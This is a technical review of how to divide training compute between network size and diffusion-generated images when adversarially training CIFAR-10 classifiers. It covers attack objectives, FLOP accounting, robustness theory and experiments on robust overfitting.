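# Compute trade-offs between model size and synthetic data volume in adversarial training

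## What adversarial training does and what it costs

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. At every training step, an attack algorithm alters the training examples to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered versions. Because of the attack, a training step with the usual settings takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

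A fixed computing budget can go towards a larger network or towards training on more images. Since about 2021, generative models (networks that produce new images resembling the ones they trained on) have been able to supply as many images as the budget allows. Almost all research on how to divide the budget uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels in one of ten classes, such as airplane, cat or truck.

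### The objective and the attack

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. On CIFAR-10, "close" usually means that the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 8 each. On a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is ε = 8/255, or about 3%. If x is an image with true class y and δ is the change, then x + δ is an adversarial example when ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the network's top-scoring class for x + δ is not y. Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ.

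Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in the form that nearly all later work has kept:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the set of network parameters, L is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and E is the average over images and their labels. For each image, the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted change. Training seeks the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Without the inner maximum, the formula would describe ordinary training.

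Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random δ within the limit and repeats one update:

δₖ = Π [ δₖ₋₁ + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x + δₖ₋₁, y) ) ]

The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the image, shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by the same amount α. Then Π clips any value outside the permitted range. The CIFAR-10 studies most relevant to the budget question use 10 steps of α = 2/255, and a pixel value can cross its full permitted range in eight.

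The network then trains on x + δ as if it were a normal image. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when δ is the exact maximiser and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and got final losses in a narrow range, which they took as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst any gradient-based attack can do. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with 7 attack steps, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

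Most work with generated images uses a different loss, TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error under attack into two parts. One part is the images that the network gets wrong in any case. The other is the images that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. Reducing one part can increase the other. In a toy example from the same work, stripes of width ε along a line alternate between two classes. An attacker can fool a perfectly accurate classifier at every point of that line, while a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time and no attack makes it worse. The TRADES loss puts a price on the conflict:

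CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The vector f(x) holds the network's probabilities for the ten classes. CE, the cross-entropy, is the standard classification loss on the clean image, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities shift under attack. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalizes that shift. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues noted that unlabelled images can help to estimate the KL term because it does not use the label y. By the same reasoning, a generated image with a doubtful label is still of some use for this term.

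### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. No one can try every change, so every published figure is accuracy against a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it.

For years, weak attacks made defenses look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures of PGD to two causes. The first is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the results. The second is that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero when a network gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the attack stalls even if an adversarial example is close by. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any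 of its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the gap was over 10 percentage points.

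Networks with proper adversarial training lose much less accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the gap between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack at about one point. They used the PGD figures, which take less compute to produce, to fit their scaling laws (formulas that predict loss from model size and data). A one-point gap still matters because many of the gains in dispute are no larger. For comparison, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained one configuration five times and got an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.35%, plus or minus 0.12 points.

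### The networks and the generated images

Nearly all the models in these studies are WideResNets, a family of image networks introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). The name WRN-d-w gives the depth d, in layers, and a width multiplier w, which sets how many channels each layer has. The layers come in three groups: 16w channels on a 32-by-32 grid, 32w on a 16-by-16 grid, and 64w on an 8-by-8 grid. The number of parameters, N, grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, so doubling the width of WRN-40-4 to get WRN-40-8 raises N from 8.9 million to 35.7 million. WRN-28-10, with about 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16, with about 267 million, recur throughout the literature.

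The generated images mostly come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The best known in adversarial training research is EDM, introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022). For CIFAR-10, the generator normally trains only on the 50,000 training images. It can produce an image of a requested class, so each image already has a label.

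The standard measure of how good such images are is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed. To compute it, one passes the real and the generated images through Inception, an existing image-recognition network, and records its internal features. Each set of features is then summarised as a Gaussian, with mean m and covariance C for the real images and m′ and C′ for the generated ones:

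FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

An FID of zero means the two Gaussians coincide, and lower is better. Heusel and colleagues confirmed that FID rises steadily as one adds noise, blur or black rectangles to images. EDM reaches 1.79 on CIFAR-10.

Small samples inflate FID estimates, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes about its own figures, which are based on 10,000 images. The usual sample is 50,000, and values are comparable only at equal sample sizes. FID also compares whole collections of images, so a generator that merely reproduced its training images would score close to zero while adding nothing new to the classifier's training data.

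### Counting the cost of one step

A natural unit of compute here is the forward pass, which means running one image through the network once to get a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates two gradients at each layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. Each gradient takes about as much compute as that layer's part of the forward pass, so the whole backward pass takes about as much as two forward passes. An ordinary training step therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per image.

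Bartoldson and colleagues did the same calculation for TRADES with 10 PGD steps. An attack step requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the image but not the weights, so its backward pass takes 1 unit of compute instead of the usual 2.

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean prediction, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| 10 attack steps, each one forward pass and one backward pass to the image | 20 |
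| Predictions on the clean and the attacked image, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights, through both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Adversarial training with 10 attack steps takes 27 forward passes, nine times the 3 needed for ordinary training. Reusing the clean prediction could save one pass. With K attack steps the total is 2K + 7, so a single-step attack would take 9 passes, three times ordinary training, and 20 steps would take 47. A compute budget can therefore also go toward more attack steps, although most comparisons of model size and data hold the number at 10.

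Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) count compute a little differently in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, treating a backward pass as equal to two forward passes. If the same rule is applied to the attack, each attack step equals 3 forward passes instead of 2, and ten steps equal 30 instead of 20. Totals from the two groups can therefore be compared only by order of magnitude.

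### From one step to a whole run

The cost of a full run follows from the size of the network and the number of images it processes, D. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications, and give a simple rule for WideResNets on CIFAR-10:

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

Across more than 9,000 measurements, covering 233 combinations of model and dataset, the rule was never off by more than 1%.

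The constant looks very large next to the one for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts training at about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOPs, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, for a total of 6.

The attack accounts for a factor of nine. The rest comes from convolution, in which a WideResNet slides a small set of weights across the whole image and so uses each weight many times. A weight in the first group of layers is used at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions per image, one in the second group at 256, and one in the third at 64. The number of channels doubles from group to group, so the numbers of weights in the groups are in a ratio of roughly 1 to 4 to 16, and the average weight is used at about 146 positions. At two FLOPs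 per position, 27 forward passes take about 7,900 FLOPs per weight for each image, which is 1% above the measured constant.

Some of the contrast with language models is thus due to units, since D counts whole images for image classifiers and single tokens for language models. The figure of 7822 is also specific to 32-by-32 images, because the same network on 64-by-64 images would do four times the computation per image with no more parameters.

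An independent measurement by Debenedetti and colleagues puts one forward pass of WRN-28-10 at 10.5 billion FLOPs. Multiplying that by 27 gives 2.84 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per training image, which agrees with the 2.82 × 10¹¹ obtained by multiplying 7822 by 36 million parameters.

For a sense of scale, take WRN-70-16 and 100 million images, the setting of the best CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues trained:

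7822 × (267 × 10⁶) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

Training WRN-28-10 on the same images takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The compute that takes the large network through 100 million images would take the small one through about 740 million. Because N and D enter the rule only as a product, model size can be traded for data at the same total compute, but the formula does not predict which combination gives the more robust model. The larger run took Wang and colleagues about two weeks on eight A100 processors. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training a language model the size of the smallest original Llama, with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, takes nearly 200 times as much compute as that run.

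### Unique images and images seen

"More synthetic data" can mean a larger pool of different images, or a longer run in which the network processes more images, repeats included. Only the longer run increases training compute, because D in the compute rule is the number of images processed.

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on pool size, an epoch is always 50,000 images, however many the pool contains, so a run of 400 epochs uses 20 million. Three in ten of those are original CIFAR-10 pictures, and the other 14 million are drawn from the generated pool. With a pool of 1 million, each generated image is used about 14 times. With a pool of 50 million, at least 36 million images are never used. Both runs take about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs on WRN-28-10. If the second model is hardly better than the first, that is evidence about the value of variety at a fixed length of training, but it doesn't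 show what a run fifty times as long would do.

Bartoldson and colleagues set up their scaling-law runs the other way, generating enough images for the network to see nearly every one just once. A larger D therefore meant both more unique images and more computation. The exceptions were minor. For example, rounding in the batch size led to 120,000 repeats in a run of 5 million images. A curve from one design can flatten while a curve from the other keeps rising, without the two results contradicting each other. The number of images seen and the number of unique images can also differ for a single model. Their most robust network saw 500 million images, of which 300 million were unique synthetic ones.

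Repeating images matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training because of robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls when a network keeps training on too few images.

### Costs outside the count

The figure of 7822 covers only the training loop. Published FLOP counts usually exclude the compute used beforehand to train the generator and sample from it.

The generator only has to be trained once, and other groups have already done this for CIFAR-10, so Wang and colleagues downloaded a trained EDM model. They had to train their own generators for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

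Each new synthetic image takes compute to generate. Debenedetti and colleagues left this compute out as negligible next to training, and noted that many runs can share the same images. That is fair for their own experiments, which reused a million images released by another group, but not for runs that see each image once. EDM's default setting for CIFAR-10 takes 18 denoising steps, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) lists as 35 evaluations of the generator network per image. That is more than the 27 passes that adversarial training needs, though those passes go through a different network.

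Wang and colleagues took 10.92 hours on four A100s to sample 5 million images with 20 steps per image, or 8.7 processor-hours per million. Their adversarial training took about 4.6 processor-hours per million images with WRN-28-10 and 26.5 with WRN-70-16. Generating an image therefore took nearly twice as much processor time as training the smaller network on it once, and about a third as much as training the larger one.

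Reusing synthetic images during training lowers the share of compute spent on sampling them. In the 100-million-image run, which had a pool of 50 million, sampling would add roughly a sixth to the processor time. Leaving sampling out always understates the compute that fresh images require, and the error is largest for a small network that sees a great many images once each. Bartoldson and colleagues could spread the sampling compute over eight model sizes that shared the same image sets, but for someone who wants a single robust model and has no ready-made images to download, all of it goes toward that one model.

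## What theory predicts about data and model size

Theorists have proposed that networks have low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 because they have too few training images or too few parameters. Each explanation rests on a simplified mathematical model, and the two models have too little in common to yield a rule for dividing compute between model size and synthetic data. The results do help explain when generated images can improve robustness and why a larger network might make up for a poor generator.

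### Why robustness needs more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly every training image correctly under attack. Its accuracy on test images was 47% under attack and about 87% without. The network was large enough to be robust on the training images, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

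To see whether such a gap could be unavoidable, they analysed a simple problem with two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, where d is the number of input values. One cloud is centred at a vector θ and the other at −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^¼. When d is large, all the coordinates together predict the class well, even though any single coordinate predicts it poorly.

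One labelled example (x, y), with y = +1 or −1, is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy here. The classifier sets w = yx and labels a new point x′ by the sign of ⟨w, x′⟩. The class signal contributes about d to this inner product and the noise contributes about σ²√d, so the noise is small relative to the signal if σ is a small enough multiple of d^¼.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can lower the sum by ε times the total absolute value of w's entries. With one example, w is mostly noise with entries of size σ, so the attack removes about εσd from a signal of d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n and the attack's effect to εσd/√n. The signal therefore exceeds the attack's effect once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², or ε²√d.

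Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice, up to a constant, for ε between about ¼·d^(−¼) and ¼. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has robust accuracy close to chance. The best estimate of θ from n examples has small entries. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every point of one class and add it to every point of the other. The two classes are then indistinguishable to anyone who has only those n examples.

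The gap grows with the dimension d because the attacker can alter every coordinate, including the extra ones that make up for extra noise in ordinary classification. Going from 32-by-32 to 64-by-64 images multiplies d by four, which in this model doubles the number of examples needed for robust classification, while ordinary classification still needs only one.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and rounding each value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Adding a rounding layer reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

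*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) shows that, in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result for the Gaussian clouds, because they are unusually easy for ordinary learning but not for learning under attack.

### Why the extra samples need no labels

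Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied the same Gaussian clouds and found that the extra examples needed for robust accuracy can all be unlabeled. They scaled the problem so that ordinary accuracy takes n₀ labeled examples and robust accuracy takes about n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) examples. Their method, self-training, fits a classifier to the n₀ labeled examples, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then trains on the guesses.

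Many guesses are wrong, but they do limited harm. Multiplying each example by its guessed label and averaging the results gives θ scaled by the difference between the shares of right and wrong guesses, plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Carmon and colleagues showed that this difference is at least 1/6 with high probability, which corresponds to about 58% correct labels. Wrong guesses shorten the average vector, but a linear classifier depends only on its direction. They also lead to a larger constant in the theorem, 288 for unlabeled examples against 4 for labeled ones.

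Irrelevant examples are more harmful. If only a share α of the unlabeled data contains any information about the class, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α, and the total number by 1/α². For example, if half the data is irrelevant, four times as many examples are needed in total.

In their experiments, 500,000 unlabeled images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack from 55.4%, for the original TRADES model, to 62.5%. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with true ones added at most one point. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gave a similar explanation. It splits the robust error much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part needs labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported that unlabeled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the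 gain from the same number of labeled ones.

These theorems assume new samples from the true distribution, but a generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has no information beyond those images. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that starts from n samples, including training a generator, drawing a billion images from it and training a classifier on them. In the Gaussian model, if only the samples are available, fitting a Gaussian to them and sampling from it would only recover the average that one could compute directly. So if generated images help on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training must leave some of the information in the original images unused.

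### When generated images can replace real ones

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, worked out conditions under which training on generated images would produce a classifier as robust as one trained on the true distribution. In their method, a non-robust classifier labels the generated images. The first condition is that it labels every realistic image correctly. The requirements for the generator then depend on the capacity of the robust network.

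When the network being trained is small, the generator must match the true distribution. A small network can't classify every image correctly, and training reduces its errors most on the kinds of images it sees most often. If the generator produces too many images of one kind and too few of another, the network will make too many errors on the second kind.

If the network has unlimited capacity, the generator has to meet only two conditions. It must cover the true distribution, so that every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. The proportions don't matter, because the network can fit all of the images. The generator must also never produce an unrealistic image that lies within attack range of a realistic one and has a different label. Adversarial training pushes the network to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image, and the network can't do this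 if the neighbourhood contains two conflicting labels.

The second case may explain why even extremely blurry synthetic images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class and drew a million such images from the fits. Mixing them with real images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points.

This implies that, for a fixed budget, a larger network can partly make up for a worse generator, and the paper's tests with networks of different sizes point the same way. But a kind of real image that has "some chance of appearing" may still take a very long time to appear. If a generator produces it once in a million draws, a run of 100 million images contains about a hundred of them. Assuming unlimited capacity therefore also means assuming unlimited compute, and a poor generator can require both a larger network and a longer run.

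Neither more synthetic data nor a larger model helps if the synthetic distribution misses part of the real one. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows for ordinary training that, in this case, the best classifier has the same error on synthetic data as one constructed to be wrong in the missing part. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, 2025), which also studies ordinary training, derives that test error falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows, so some intermediate mix with real data is best.

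Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, put a bound on what an imperfect generator can cost. They measured robustness as the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Now pair generated images with real images of the same class, in whatever way makes the average distance between partners smallest. This smallest average is the conditional Wasserstein distance, W. For any classifier, and provided the class proportions agree,

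| Rob(real) − Rob(generated) | ≤ W

The proof takes one step. An adversarial example for one partner is also an adversarial example for the other, and its distance from the second partner exceeds its distance from the first by at most the distance between the partners.

Sehwag and colleagues split robustness on real images into three terms: robustness on the generated training set, minus the loss in going from that set to fresh generated images, minus the loss in going from generated to real images. More samples reduce the first loss. The second depends on the quality of the generator, and W bounds it regardless of how many images are drawn. This is a reason to expect gains from more generated data to level off, though the bound does not predict where and does not include network size. W is hard to estimate from samples, and for attacks of size 8/255 the bound is of little use unless paired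 generated and real images differ by less than that on average.

### Why smooth fitting needs large networks

The best-known argument for size is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved for nearly any family of functions with N adjustable parameters. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. If the constant is small, a small change to an image can't change the output much. Suppose the labels contain some noise, with variance s², and a function fits n training points with an average squared error of s² − γ or less, so that it has fitted part of the noise. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

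Lipschitz constant ≥ (γ/s) · √(nd/N)

A function with only about n parameters can fit n data points in d dimensions, but its Lipschitz constant will be of order √d. Keeping the constant near 1 requires about n·d parameters.

The proof starts with a single function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that in high dimensions a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The probability that f fits n random labels of +1 and −1 is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with N parameters behaves like a collection of about exp(N) functions, so N has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the labels. Bubeck and Sellke also described a function that reaches this limit by placing a smooth bump on every training point. Each bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its label, so the function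 in effect stores the whole training set.

For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. WRN-28-10 has fewer parameters than this (36 million), and WRN-70-16 has more (267 million). The square root of n·d divided by the parameter count is 2.1 for the smaller network and 0.76 for the larger, so under the law the larger one could be about 2.7 times smoother.

These figures depend heavily on d. Real images fill only a small part of pixel space, and Bubeck and Sellke hoped that an "effective dimension" could replace the pixel count. For MNIST they tried values from 15 to 150, which gave 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke called this comparison highly speculative. The same range of effective dimensions for CIFAR-10 would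 give 0.75 to 7.5 million parameters, and even WRN-40-4 is larger than that.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound under an assumption about the shape of the data that is weaker than isoperimetry, as long as N times a logarithmic factor stays below about 61n. For CIFAR-10, that limit is about 3 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of WRN-28-10. Above it, the proven smoothness bound falls in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, so it is a weaker argument for very large networks.

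The law also measures changes by Euclidean distance, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack limits each pixel separately. More importantly, it applies to networks that fit noise in their training set, and Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training before that happens can avoid its conclusion. Long runs on generated images may avoid it too. For a pool of 50 million images, n·d is about 1.5 × 10¹¹, or 575 times the number of parameters in WRN-70-16. But a network that sees each image only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise its label, and the law sets no minimum size for networks that don't memorise labels.

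The law also does not cover accuracy on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a start on it by proving that a smooth function that has fitted noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data, if the attack is small enough. Its general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. This matches the bound in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) for arbitrary bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound barely depends on the number of images.

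### Simple models in which more data or more parameters hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more training data can increase an adversarially trained model's loss on clean test data. They used Gaussian data with a linear loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, and a cap on the size of each weight. The outcome depends on how the attack strength, ε, compares with μ, the strength of the class signal in each coordinate. Under a weak attack, more data always helps. If ε is at least μ, the clean loss eventually rises with every added example.

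A coordinate whose signal μ is weaker than the attack strength ε is useless under attack. In a small sample, chance can make the signal look stronger than it is, so the trained model uses the coordinate, which helps on clean images. With more data, the estimate settles near μ and adversarial training gives the coordinate zero weight, so clean performance gets worse while the loss under attack improves.

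Min and colleagues also reported a middle range, with ε just below μ, in which the clean loss falls, rises and falls again. Their proof for this range looks faulty. When the sample average of a coordinate is smaller than ε, their formula gives it the largest permitted weight with the wrong sign, although a weight of zero has a lower robust loss. If the weight is set to zero instead, the clean loss falls steadily for every ε below μ. They did see the rise and fall in simulations that measured classification error, so the effect may be real under other losses.

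In a second model, which also counts errors, more data hurts only when ε exceeds the whole distance between the classes. Gowal and colleagues explicitly assume that this does not happen with realistic images.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) uses the linear loss to compare robust and ordinary models on clean data. As the amount of data grows, the gap between them first widens and then closes if ε is below μ, but widens towards a fixed limit if ε is above μ. The paper contains the same faulty formula, but correcting it doesn't change this pattern.

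Extra parameters can also increase the error under attack, which challenges the case for large networks more directly. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, studied two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. The target is a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise, the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and the numbers of parameters, examples and input dimensions all grow in proportion. They derived an exact formula for the robust error in this case, and simulations with 100 dimensions and 300 examples matched it closely.

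Without an attack, the largest networks had the lowest error. An attack at ε = 1 is harsh, since it can shift the true target by a full standard deviation of its signal, and trained networks of every size did worse under it than a model that always outputs zero. But extra parameters also hurt at ε = 0.1 when data was plentiful. In one setting with at least 100 examples per input dimension, the error rose with network size over the whole range.

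This does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke, whose law applies only to networks that fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard argued that a robust model may perform better if it does not fit its training points exactly, and a smaller network that misses some of them can be smoother. The fixed first layer probably matters as well, because extra width adds more random features but not better ones. Peter cites earlier work in which random-feature models were not robust at any size, while certain models based on the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to network training, satisfied the law once N reached about n·d.

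Recent theoretical results on overfitting are also mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes such kernel-based networks less robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its training data perfectly and still have low robust test error if the attack is weak enough relative to the signal and noise in the data.

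### From theorems to budgets

None of these theorems gives the exponents needed to decide how to split ten times more compute between N and D for a WideResNet. They are stated in terms of parameters and distinct training examples, while compute depends on the total number of images seen, including repeats. The constants don't help either, because the bound they give is too weak. Peter's version of the original law states them explicitly, and the minimum Lipschitz constant it guarantees for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is below 0.005, which rules out almost nothing.

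Theory comes closest to predicting a learning curve in much simpler settings. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) tracks how adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent progresses, but for data from two Gaussian classes. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) measures how model size trades off against data, but for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. In its synthetic experiments, the number of extra examples needed under attack grew with the square of the attack radius. Each doubling of model capacity reduced that number, by 19% for the first doubling and 8% for the fourth. For adversarially trained image networks, researchers have to measure the corresponding rates in training runs.

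## Experiments that vary the amount of synthetic data

An adversarially trained network can become less robust if it trains for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each training update), and ended at 48.6%, even though the loss under attack on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It means that using more compute to train longer on a fixed set of images eventually lowers robust accuracy.

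### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with every learning-rate schedule they tried. TRADES doesn't prevent it either. In their reproduction, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. The published TRADES result depended on early stopping, and plain PGD training did about as well when it was also stopped early.

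Wider networks reached higher peak robustness, but at every width the final network was much less robust than the best checkpoint.

Rice and colleagues then tested other remedies on a ResNet-18, a smaller image network. Early stopping gave 53.1% accuracy. Penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0% at the end of training. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 more real images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, although accuracy varied widely between epochs and averaged 52.9% at the end.

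### Generated images as a remedy

Those 500,000 images came from outside CIFAR-10. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with a million images from a DDPM, an early diffusion model, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust overfitting disappeared, and the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 rose from 54.4% to 60.7%. The generated images alone worked better than the 50,000 real ones alone, though the outside images still gave the highest robust accuracy, 63.1%. Gowal and colleagues later raised the gain from generated data to as much as 8.96 points.

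Generated images may help where cutout and mixup didn't because they stay less close to the training images. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other images from that source. For mixup, 96% of the neighbours were training images and 0.3% were test images. For the DDPM, 22% were training images and 20% were test images, so its images were about as close to unseen pictures as to the training set.

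Data augmentation and synthetic images partly substitute for each other. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, raised the accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 3.1 points without extra images, provided they also averaged the network's weights over recent training steps. When they added the DDPM images, CutMix gave no gain for WRN-28-10 and 0.6 points for the much larger WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues used a million images from the better EDM generator and found that CutMix lowered the accuracy of WRN-28-10 by half a point.

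### A larger pool at fixed compute

Wang and colleagues also ran the most detailed experiment on quantity, training WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with pools of up to 50 million EDM images. Every run processed 20 million images, so all runs used the same training compute. In the table, the uses per image follow from the mix of 30% real and 70% generated images, and the accuracies are percentages under AutoAttack.

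| Generated images in the pool | Average uses of each | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
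| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy peaked after 91 of 400 epochs, then fell nine points over the remaining 309, which used more than three quarters of the compute. With more generated images, the best checkpoint came later, and with 500,000 or more it came at the end of the run. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.6% with no generated images to 91.1% with a million, and changed little beyond that.

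In the first three rows, accuracy peaked after the network had trained on the average image, real or generated, a similar number of times: 91 with no generated images, 86 with 50,000 and 91 with 100,000. With 200,000, the whole run used each image only 80 times on average, and accuracy had barely started to fall by the end. This pattern suggests that the start of overfitting depends on the average number of repeats across the whole mixture, although three runs can't establish a rule and the learning-rate schedule also has an effect. Every run with generated images still used each real image about 120 times, which did no visible harm when the pool was large.

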